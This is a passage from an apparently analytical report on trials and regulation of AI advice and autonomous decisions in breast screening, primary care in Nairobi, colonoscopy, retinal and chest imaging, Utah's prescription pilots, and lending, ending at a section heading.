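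Studies that hid the software's output from radiologists while they read offer a rough comparison. In one of these, another Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, AI acted as an independent reader, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. Hernström and colleagues report that adding AI raised detection by only 4–5% in this study and a Hungarian one. The difference suggests that seeing the advice while reading matters, but the studies also used different software and cut-offs. A trial could test this by randomly switching the marks and visible scores on and off while keeping the triage.

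The radiologists did not follow the software blindly. Among the first 80,000 women, it placed 490 in the top 1%, and radiologists recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer. Automatic recall would have brought in the other 301 women. To judge the radiologists' filtering, one would need to know how many of those 301 had cancer, but Lång and colleagues could not determine this because they counted only cancers confirmed after a recall.

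The advantage in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to use the software as biopsy results came back. Newer software may also be better at sorting mammograms by risk. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a later version of Transpara gives the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. Both versions give the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so in a scheme like MASAI's, a single radiologist would still read the mammograms of more than half of the women who later develop one.

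### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's software, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points in a visit. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell offers advice that the officer can ignore. A red warning blocks the screen until the officer acknowledges it, but she can then leave her decision unchanged.

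Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that about 29% of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with about 35% without it, and about 49% had a treatment error, compared with about 57%.

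These results took a lot of work to achieve. An earlier version gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often disregarded correct advice. Penda then made the checks automatic and changed several details:

- **Timing.** Warnings first appeared when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, after the clinician had explained the plan and would have found it awkward to retract. Penda moved them to the moment the clinician finished a field in the record.
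- **Thresholds.** Red warnings about incomplete histories were so frequent that clinicians might have begun to ignore them all, so Penda made the rule more lenient.
- **Speed.** Responses slowed down as more clinicians used the tool, and engineers cut the average to under three seconds.

Even then, clinicians took little notice of the warnings at first. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved, and ran the software silently for the control group to get a comparable figure. The share started at 35–40% in both groups. Penda's managers then appointed enthusiasts in each clinic, coached individuals and showed clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The error reductions above come from this later period. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower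 with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance.

Ranking clinicians by unresolved warnings counts disagreement with the software against them. This helps patients as long as most warnings are right, but it also gives clinicians a reason to give in to wrong ones. Visits also took longer, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

A more serious problem with the ratings is that the physicians judged the notes, not the patients. The tool prompted clinicians to write more, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. This matters most for history-taking, where errors fell by 32%. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was also only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect, though such noise is more likely to obscure a real difference than to create a false one.

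Patients reported no clear difference in how they felt. Eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. About 60% of patients gave no answer. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors.

### The second Penda trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a second trial, run from April to July 2025, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Most of the researchers were from outside Penda and none were from OpenAI. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and telephoned the officers' patients after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering from a missed diagnosis.

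| | First study | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Extra efforts to increase use | Coaching and individual rankings | None |
| Main measure | Errors in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result with AI Consult | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | Failure in 2.2% of patients, against 2.0% without it |
| Patient benefit shown | No | No |

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Without adjustment, failure was slightly more common with the tool. Some adjustment was necessary because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics (one had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group). But because the adjustment reverses the direction of the result, the result is only weak evidence for or against the tool.

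The researchers had planned the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial also started four days after the first study ended. Unless Penda kept the same groups, some control clinicians had recently used the tool and may have retained what they learned from it.

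As before, the notes improved when clinicians had the tool, with a panel of Kenyan family physicians more likely to judge the diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red warnings and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the warnings fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the panel considered their response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Rejecting the few bad warnings would have been a useful check on the tool, but the clinicians also set aside many good ones.

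*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), another study in African primary care, also suggests that much good advice goes unused. Clinicians fully removed a risk present in their first notes in only 8% of visits. The study also reports that they adopted harmful and beneficial outputs at different rates, and calls for changes to the tool's design and local safeguards.

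A small average effect can still include patients for whom the advice mattered a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her find signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. One such case among thousands of patients would barely change a failure rate of 2%.

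A study at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria added to the doubt about judging care from notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* by Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after seeing a language model's comments. Academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the revised plans, but physicians at the clinics, who had examined the same patients, saw little or no improvement.

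### Colonoscopy and heart tracings

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, randomised trials give the strongest evidence of benefit in colonoscopy and breast screening. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the bowel. Detection software draws a box around anything on the screen that resembles one. The doctor decides whether to remove it, and a laboratory then checks whether a removed polyp was an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

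*Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy* (Hassan et al., 2023) pooled 21 randomised trials with 18,232 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.0% of patients with the detection software and 35.9% without it. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (Soleymanjahi et al., 2024) reviewed 44 trials and reported nearly the same rates.

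Examining patients twice can reveal errors that usually go unnoticed. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Miss Rate of Colorectal Neoplasia* (2022), Wallace and colleagues gave 230 patients two colonoscopies in a row, one with AI software and one without, in random order. The first examination missed 32.4% of adenomas without the software and 15.5% with it.

However, many of the additional adenomas are small, and most small adenomas never become cancer. In *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Detection of Advanced Neoplasias* (2023), a Spanish trial by Mangas-Sanjuan and colleagues of 3,213 people with a positive stool test, doctors found the more dangerous growths in 34.8% of patients when they used the software and 34.6% when they didn't. Hassan and colleagues found that doctors using the software removed more harmless polyps, 0.52 per examination compared with 0.34 without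 it. The trials were too short to show whether fewer people developed cancer. Hospital records help answer a separate question, whether doctors lose skill as they get used to the software's boxes.

Evidence that advice saves lives is rare, but *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin et al., 2024) reports some from a trial of nearly 16,000 hospital patients in Taiwan. Software read patients' electrocardiograms and warned physicians about those at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the group without them, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The warning did not name a disease, so it probably helped by drawing physicians' attention to patients who needed closer care.

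### Why trials look better than laboratory studies

In Dratsch's mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists did badly when the software was wrong. These trials show no results as alarming, partly because wrong advice is less common in them. Suppose wrong advice misleads a clinician in half of the cases she would otherwise have got right. She makes up to 15 extra errors per 100 cases if 30% of the advice is wrong, as in the main part of Dratsch's experiment, but at most 2 if 4% is wrong, as with the red warnings at Penda. Good advice in the other cases can easily outweigh those 2 errors. Clinicians may therefore be just as easy to mislead in a clinic as in a laboratory.

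This explanation fits screening less well because most flags there are false, although radiologists expect false flags and routinely dismiss them. A low score for a woman with cancer is more dangerous, but this error appeared to be rare in MASAI.

The workflows in trials were also safer. Dratsch's readers saw a suggested grade while forming their opinion, whereas MASAI's radiologists read the image before turning on the AI's marks, and AI Consult commented on what the clinician had already written. A doctor performing a colonoscopy needs only a second or two to check an area that the software has wrongly marked. Penda's long list of repairs also shows that a tool may go through many versions before a trial, so trials probably overstate the benefit a clinic would get from software it had just installed.

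Finally, a laboratory experiment can count every case in which advice turned a right answer into a wrong one, but a trial like MASAI cannot. If a radiologist in MASAI dismissed a shadow because of a low AI score, and would otherwise have recalled the woman, her cancer is among the 82 interval cancers, but nobody can tell which one it is. The overall result can improve even if the advice harms some patients.

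### The missing comparison

All these trials compared clinicians who had software with clinicians who did not. None had a group in which the software decided alone, so they show whether advice helps clinicians but not whether a clinician's validation improves on the software's decisions. That second question may matter because, in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, people with AI usually did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

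An ethics committee would have good reason to refuse a trial in which GPT-4o treated infants unsupervised, and AI Consult, which comments on a clinician's plan, was not built for that. In screening, researchers can get part of the answer without changing anyone's care. The software scores each image before a radiologist reads it, so they could record what a fixed cut-off would have decided and compare it with the radiologists' decisions. To assess the cases where only the software would have recalled a woman, researchers would have to wait for interval cancers and the next screening round, and even then they could not be sure when a tumour first became visible. Lång and colleagues planned to store MASAI's mammograms so that researchers could rerun them with newer software, which would allow the same comparison.

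## Diagnostic systems that act without a clinician's approval

A few medical products already issue results that no clinician has approved, which none of those trials allowed. These products work at level A3 on Liu and Liu's scale. The American exemption for advisory software doesn't cover them, because it is meant for software whose recommendations a professional can review individually. Regulators have instead authorized them for particular tasks, on evidence that varies widely in quality.

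### LumineticsCore

Diabetes can cause diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can end in blindness. Treatment works best before patients notice any loss of sight, so doctors advise regular eye examinations, but many patients never make the separate appointment. LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, allows primary care clinics to do the test. An assistant photographs both eyes, and the software returns a result within minutes. The clinic refers patients who test positive to an eye specialist, and those who test negative repeat the test in 12 months. The FDA authorised the product in April 2018, and The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* calls it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

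Abràmoff and colleagues reported the trial behind the authorisation in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). Staff with no experience of photographing retinas tested 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 American primary care sites. A specialist reading centre judged more detailed images of the same eyes. The analysis covered 819 of the 900 people.

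| Software's result | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 173 | 65 |
| Negative | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity was 87% and specificity 90%, above the trial's targets of 85% and 82.5%. About one negative result in 23 was wrong, as was just over one positive result in four. A specialist corrects a false positive at the next appointment, but nobody reviews a false negative until the following year's test unless the patient's sight gets worse first. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software, and the company paid for the trial, but the reading centre was independent.

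The trial did not compare the software with ordinary eye doctors, but for many patients the realistic alternative is no examination. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf et al., 2024) reports on 164 young people with diabetes who were randomly assigned either to take the software's test at their usual clinic or to be referred to an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group completed the test, while only 22% of the second group saw an eye doctor within six months. Of the 25 people with an abnormal result, 16 (64%) went on to see a specialist.

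If the software finds 87% of cases and 64% of those patients follow the referral, about 56% of people with the disease reach a specialist. An eye doctor who never missed a case would do worse if fewer than 56% of patients turned up. The comparison is rough because the first percentage comes from adults and the second from young people.

The software can also save specialists' time. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity* (Abràmoff et al., 2023) describes a trial at a Bangladeshi eye hospital, where the clinic completed about 40% more visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour when the software tested the patients first.

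Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for its software's performance and carries malpractice insurance. Abràmoff, Tobey and Char defend this arrangement in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020). A primary care doctor usually can't judge a retinal photograph, so holding her responsible for the reading would make little sense. The company does not accept liability for a clinic that tests the wrong patients or forgets to make referrals. It is also unclear how much the arrangement would help a patient whose disease the software missed, since a missed case alone does not prove a defect.

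### ChestLink

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, issues final reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal and leaves all others to radiologists. It received European certification in 2022 as a class IIb device. Oxipit first runs the software on a hospital's old X-rays to estimate how many it could report, then has radiologists check its reports before letting it report alone.

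In the most informative study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran ChestLink on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals and compared its results with the judgement of specialist chest radiologists. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%. The radiologists who wrote the original hospital reports noted an abnormality in only about 72% of the abnormal X-rays. That figure probably understates their skill, because radiologists may deliberately leave out harmless or long-known findings.

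Because of this caution, ChestLink cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays. It also cleared 10 abnormal ones, one of which showed an urgent finding, so it cleared 130 in total, about one in 12 of all the images. A hospital where many patients are sick would therefore save little work, but a primary care service, where most chest X-rays are normal, should save more.

### Vara's certificate

On September 2, 2026, Vara (2026), a Berlin company, announced a class IIb certificate for what it calls autonomous triage of screening mammograms. The software may report examinations it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist must read every other examination. The certificate covers organised population screening, and The Next Web reports that it excludes diagnostic work and women with symptoms. Vara has not named the notified body that assessed the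 product.

Vara's new certificate permits autonomous triage, which goes further than both MASAI and Vara's previous certificate. In MASAI, a radiologist still read every image. The previous certificate covered decision support as an independent second reader, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara granted CE mark for AI breast imaging software*. Programmes don't have to adopt autonomous triage, and some countries' guidelines forbid it.

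Vara cites the German study PRAIM as an important part of its evidence. In PRAIM, 119 radiologists at 12 sites used the software for 260,739 of 463,094 women. With the software, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. But The Next Web points out that radiologists read all the mammograms in PRAIM and chose when to use the software. A radiologist could therefore still find a cancer in an image that the software had labelled normal. The study is good evidence for using the software to advise radiologists, but only indirect evidence for using it to clear women automatically.

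Vara puts more emphasis on its monitoring system, ATMON, which sets the cut-off for each site, tracks changes in mammography equipment and daily performance, and returns the site to full reading by radiologists if the measurements fall outside a set range. Vara describes this as the human oversight that the AI Act will require. If so, people would oversee sites rather than individual mammograms, which Article 14 appears to allow.

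### Clearing 6,000 mammograms

In the earlier screening example, 60 of 10,000 women have cancer. Suppose the software clears the 6,000 mammograms with the lowest scores, and one of the 60 cancers is among them. One cancer in 6,000 is roughly the rate among low-scoring women in MASAI.

If two radiologists normally read every image, the programme needs 20,000 readings, not counting any needed to settle disagreements. With automatic clearance, they read 4,000 images, which takes 8,000 readings. At one minute per reading, the programme saves 200 hours.

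The table assumes that the radiologists would have found 73.8% of the cancers themselves, the share of known cancers that standard double reading found in MASAI. The last row shows another way to save work, dropping the second reader for everyone, and uses the earlier estimate that this misses 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women.

| Arrangement | Readings | Cancers found | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
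| Two radiologists read everything | 20,000 | 44.3 | 15.7 |
| Software clears 6,000, two radiologists read the rest | 8,000 | 43.5 | 16.5 |
| One radiologist reads everything | 10,000 | 39.9 | 20.1 |

Automatic clearance misses one cancer per 10,000 women, but radiologists would have missed that cancer about a quarter of the time, so the net increase is about 0.7 missed cancers. The true increase is probably smaller, since a tumour with a very low score may also be hard for people to see. Dropping the second reader saves less work than automatic clearance and misses about four more cancers than full double reading.

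The radiologists could also make up the loss and find as many cancers as before if they raised their sensitivity on the remaining 4,000 images from 73.8% to about 75%. They would have 200 spare hours to do this, and one in 68 images would contain a cancer, instead of one in 167. Some healthy women would also avoid a recall. At MASAI's specificity of 98.5%, radiologists would have recalled up to 90 of the 5,999 healthy women whom the software cleared, though probably fewer, because their images look the most normal.

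All of this depends on the cleared group containing only one cancer. If a new X-ray machine changed the images so that the software cleared five, the loss would rise to 3.7 cancers. Radiologists' mistakes vary from reader to reader, but this fault would recur at every site with the same machine and software.

It would also be hard to detect. ATMON may detect within days that the equipment or the distribution of scores has changed, but it can't count cancers in images that nobody reads. A programme could ask radiologists to read a random 5% of the cleared images, 300 in this example, but the sample would have only a one in 20 chance of including the single cancer. Most of the missed cancers would be found as interval cancers, up to two years later, or at the next screening round. A programme that adopts automatic clearance therefore has to either link its results to a cancer registry and accept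 a long wait for the answer, or check a very large number of normal images and lose some of the time it saved.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has allowed automatic medical decisions that go beyond reading images. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign agreements that suspend particular state rules for one company while the state observes the results. Deseret News (2026) reports that on January 6, 2026, the office announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions. Renewing a prescription requires judging that the patient's condition is stable and that the drug still suits it, even though a renewal isn't a diagnosis.

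The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, allows the software to renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. The software may not start or change a treatment, or renew controlled substances. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the software checks a national database for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, and applies clinical guidelines.

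The software must pass a case to a physician if the facts conflict, the case is complex or the database shows a different dose. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician. If the software can't match a patient to her prescription, she gets only an email address for technical support. Renewal is a narrow act, but the list of permitted drugs has more than 170 entries, including blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. A wrong renewal could therefore seriously harm some patients.

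For the first 250 patients, physicians check every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every renewal afterwards, and from then on they check only 5–10% of renewals each month. The system is advisory for the first 250 patients and automatic after that. The agreement lists what the company must measure before moving to the next stage, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no minimum for any of these measures. Either party may end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

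Reviewing the first 250 patients can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the software made a serious error in 1.2% of cases, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none among 250 patients. Seeing none among 1,250 patients would rule out, with the same confidence, only rates above about 0.24%, or one in 400. Monthly sampling is even less likely to catch rare errors. If the software issues 1,000 renewals in a month and two are dangerous, a 10% sample has a 19% chance of including at least one of them. Automation bias among the reviewing physicians could also inflate the agreement rates.

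About three months after the launch, the state published a progress report on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Physicians were still approving every renewal. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet. These results come from the advisory stage, so they show little about how the software performs alone.

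### The doctors' objections

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the software was in use. They argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment, and that patients who keep renewing a drug without one may stay on an outdated treatment for years. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that the software, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

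The next day, state officials refused to stop the programme, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that patients still had to see a clinician at regular intervals, and that the state could cancel the pilot. Physician review was a good reason not to stop the programme in April, but it doesn't justify the later stages, which were what the board feared. Doctronic gives a better answer in its proposal, which is that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, so the fair comparison is with a hurried signature rather than a full assessment. Neither side offered data on how many dangerous renewals physicians approve.

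In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the software should have access to patients' existing health records. Such access would address part of the objection about blood pressure if the records included a recent reading.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic leaves injured patients free to sue the company. It also names a physician as the prescriber of each renewal, but the state promises not to discipline her merely for being the prescriber, as long as she relied on the software and had no direct contact with the patient. This partly answers Elish's worry about moral crumple zones, though it does not protect the physician from financial liability. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that Doctronic must carry malpractice insurance covering the software's clinical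 outputs. The agreement's list of company obligations requires adequate financial resources but does not mention insurance.

### Acne treatment without a visit

In October 2026 Utah announced a programme in which software examines patients and chooses their first prescription. Adults with mild-to-moderate acne scan their faces with an app from Nolla Health and answer questions about their medical history. The software scores the acne's severity and picks from eight approved treatments, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026). All eight treatments are creams or other skin products, and Nolla's chief executive says their side effects are limited to local irritation or dryness.

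ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and TechSpot, which relies on Bloomberg, disagree about the later stages of review.

| Physicians' review | Doctronic's renewals | Acne, per ASCO AI in Oncology | Acne, per TechSpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case, before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients | First 100 prescriptions |
| Every case, after issue | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients, daily | Next 400 patients, weekly |
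| A sample, after issue | 5–10% monthly | Weekly | At least 10% monthly |

Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, they would dispute up to four of the first 100 prescriptions. A poorly chosen acne cream is unlikely to do lasting damage, so the greater danger may be missing a skin disease that looks like acne. Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones, and the law professor Sara Gerke asks in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the app is a medical device that needed FDA review.

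The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prohibits Nolla's terms of service from excluding or limiting the company's liability for physical or medical harm. Doctronic's earlier agreement has no such clause, and the state appears to have learned from it.

### The conditions for acting alone

The imaging products mainly automate the safer part of a decision. ChestLink and Vara's software can close a normal case but can't diagnose a disease, and LumineticsCore can refer a patient to a specialist but can't treat her. In Utah's two systems, by contrast, the software issues the treatment and sends doubtful cases to a physician. These systems protect patients by issuing only treatments that a clinician has already chosen or that can do little harm. The list of permitted drugs is therefore the most important safeguard,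 and Nolla's list of eight skin treatments is far more convincing than Doctronic's long list.

All five systems can refer a case to a person. In some, patients or pharmacists can request this; otherwise it happens only when the software flags a case as difficult, so an error made with high confidence goes unreviewed. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, therefore also asks for prospective studies of patients' outcomes and for clear liability before software prescribes alone. LumineticsCore comes closest to meeting both requirements. Utah's programmes are producing part of the evidence while they treat patients, which is defensible for acne cream but harder to defend for blood thinners.

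*Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) summarises a law that Utah's officials have since drafted for the 2027 legislative session. Under the draft, software that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review" could operate only under a state agreement, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. Whoever controls the software would be liable for it as a health care provider would be, and a patient could recover full damages from any one of the companies involved.

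Under the draft, meaningful review means that a licensed clinician evaluates each patient's specific output before the patient receives it, and has the authority to change it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or having only a chance to veto doesn't count, and neither does review by a clinician with too many outputs or too little time. A clinic whose doctors approve each of the software's prescriptions in four seconds would therefore be running an autonomous system, and would need the same kind of state agreement as Doctronic.

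## Experiments with loan officers and automatic underwriting

Lenders already let software decide many applications alone, so researchers can compare automatic decisions with human ones, which the medical trials did not do. They can randomly assign applications to software or people, then see who repays. In other experiments, researchers gave lenders, credit committees and bankers a model's output and varied when they saw it, how much explanation it included or how freely they could depart from it.

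### Software against underwriters

In 2013, one of the ten largest American car lenders introduced software that could do an underwriter's whole job, which is to assess the applicant, decide whether to offer a loan and set the interest rate. The lender kept its human underwriters and randomly assigned each application to one of them or to the software. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams report in *Rise of the Machines* (2021) that the lender assigned about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships this way, and that 140,000 became loans. The lender refused the other applicants or lost them to competitors, from whom car dealers also collect bids.

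For every $100 invested, the underwriters' loans earned $26.40 and the software's about $29.10, or 10.2% more. The software's loans also had a default rate 1.6 percentage points lower, or 6.8% below the underwriters' rate. But the software set interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher on average. On an $8,000 loan, that adds about $35 in interest in the first year, so borrowers paid for some of the lender's gain.

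Many of the loans were still running when the data ended, so Jansen and colleagues had to estimate their remaining profit from the history of older loans. These estimates probably don't explain the software's advantage, because it was almost as large among the about 19,000 loans whose full term had passed.

The software simply put the applicant's details into an equation the lender had derived from a regression on past loans. The underwriters instead used guidelines that sorted applicants into risk tiers, with one interest rate for each tier. The experiment therefore compared the equation with the guidelines as well as software with people, and underwriters with access to the equation might have done better.

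The software's advantage varied a great deal between types of loan.

| Loans | Software's extra profit per 100 dollars invested |
|---|---|
| All loans | 2.70 |
| Highest quarter of credit scores | 1.90 |
| Lowest quarter of credit scores | 4.10 |
| Lowest quarter of debt relative to income | 1.30 |
| Highest quarter of debt relative to income | 3.60 |
| Loan just below 125% of the car's value | 7.50 |

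The last row points to the underwriters' incentives. If a high-risk buyer wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value, the lender required an exception and a higher rate, which made its bid less likely to win. Indarte (2021), in comments also titled *Rise of the Machines*, notes that underwriters earned an average of 41 dollars per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. A loan at 124.9% let an underwriter make a competitive bid without breaking the rule. Underwriters' loans clustered just below 125%, and the borrowers there had weaker credit records but paid lower rates. The software's loans at that level were about 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years than the underwriters' loans.

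Jansen and colleagues' second explanation is that people struggle to weigh many facts at once. They call a loan complex if its outcome is hard to predict. According to the published abstract of *Rise of the Machines*, people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on complex ones. Indarte asks whether complex loans are just easier to manipulate, in which case the gap would be more evidence of poor incentives. The answer matters to a lender considering an advisory system, because advice could help underwriters who are overwhelmed by detail but would do little for those who already know that a loan is risky and want the commission.

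The result casts doubt on the common practice of referring difficult cases to people, since the software's advantage was largest in those cases. But it may not apply to all lending. An underwriter who bids for loans through a dealer has little chance to learn anything about the buyer that isn't in the file. Indarte wonders whether software would do worse in small business lending, where such knowledge matters more.

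No underwriter in the experiment saw the software's estimate before deciding. The results are strong evidence that this lender's software did better than its unaided staff, but they don't show how the staff would have done with the software's advice.

### A slider for suppliers

*Soft information* is knowledge about a borrower that is hard to put into a database, such as an explanation given in an interview. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested whether lenders make better decisions when they can add such knowledge to a model's recommendation. The 428 lenders in the study were companies that sell goods to other businesses and let them pay later. All subscribed to Credit2B, which uses a neural network to score each customer and recommend a credit line, the most the customer should owe.

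On November 30, 2018, Credit2B gave a random half of the suppliers a slider. It started at the recommended credit line, and the supplier could move it towards "conservative" or "aggressive". Credit2B told these suppliers to use it if they had private information about the customer. The other half saw only the recommendation.

The experiment compares more discretion with less and has no automatic group, because the suppliers without the slider did not all follow the model's recommendation. Before the experiment, the credit that suppliers gave differed from the recommendation by 62% on average, although some suppliers had to follow it strictly. The slider made it easier to depart from the recommendation because it changed the figure in the credit report itself, which many suppliers needed for internal approval. Departures then grew by 18% more in the slider group than in the other group.

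Suppliers with the slider did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases. Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more in their portfolios than in the others.

Almost all of this improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private ones with social media accounts, the slider made no clear difference. This fits the theory that a person adds most when she has information the model lacks. A model can process financial statements and public posts, but only the supplier has seen the message in which a customer wrote, "Rest assured, we will eventually pay you guys". Similarly, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used records from a small business lender and found that loan officers added more profit when they collected more soft information.

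The slider made payment worse among customers that had many suppliers competing for them. But orders also grew by 68% more for suppliers with the slider than for those without it. Suppliers may have knowingly accepted late payment to win business, a trade-off that a model predicting only late payment cannot take into account. This is a plausible guess, because Costello and colleagues could not trace the extra orders to particular customers.

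The main weakness is the short follow-up. A "default" here was a bill up to 30 days overdue, which is far milder than a loan that is never repaid. The researchers also did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare. Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

### Scores in Colombian credit committees

A score can also change how hard people work. BancaMia, a Colombian bank, makes unsecured loans to very small businesses that have no audited accounts. Its loan officers visit applicants and collect the facts themselves. An officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunchtime and multiplying by the price of a meal. A committee of the officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists then discusses the application. It can approve or reject the loan, pass the case to a regional manager, or send the officer back for more information.

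Paravisini and Schoar (2013), in *The Incentive Effect of IT*, introduced credit scores in eight branches over four months. A random draw at the start of each discussion put the application into one of three groups:

- The committee decided without a score.
- The committee saw the score from the start.
- The committee made a provisional decision, then saw the score and could change its mind.

Because the draw took place at the meeting, officers could not prepare some applications more carefully than others.

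Without a score, committees failed to reach a decision on 11% of applications. Scores reduced this by 4.6 percentage points and roughly halved the number of cases that went to the regional manager. Committees spent an average of 4.7 minutes on an application without a score and about 46 seconds longer when they had one, with the extra time going mainly to the applications that already took longest. The models of effort described earlier would predict the opposite, because in them a good AI model gives people less reason to think.

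The third group helps explain why. The share of cases these committees decided was 3.9 points higher than the first group's before they saw the score, and 5.2 points higher afterwards. About three-quarters of the increase came before anyone had learned anything from the score, although the two figures are too imprecise for an exact split. Paravisini and Schoar's explanation is that the loan officer knows things about the applicant that the rest of the committee doesn't. If the committee is about to see a score, the officer has less to gain from describing the applicant vaguely or slanting the facts, and the committee will look bad if it sends an easy case to the boss.

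Committees almost always kept to their provisional decisions after seeing the score. They never withdrew a rejection, and they sent only one provisionally decided case to the manager. This is evidence against the objection that they made more provisional decisions because these had no consequences.

The scores had no clear effect on defaults or on the average size of loans. The bank benefited because committees handled more difficult cases themselves without obvious harm to quality, which saved the time of managers whose base pay was at least four times a loan officer's. This isn't evidence that the scores made decisions more accurate.

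The result also supports asking officers for their own judgement before they see a score. In the experiment with veterinary radiologists, giving their own judgement first made people stick to it. At BancaMia, expecting a score seems to have made officers form a view more readily. But BancaMia's officers had colleagues in the room. An officer who works alone may feel little pressure from a score unless a supervisor compares the score with what she wrote.

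### Showing the model's reasons

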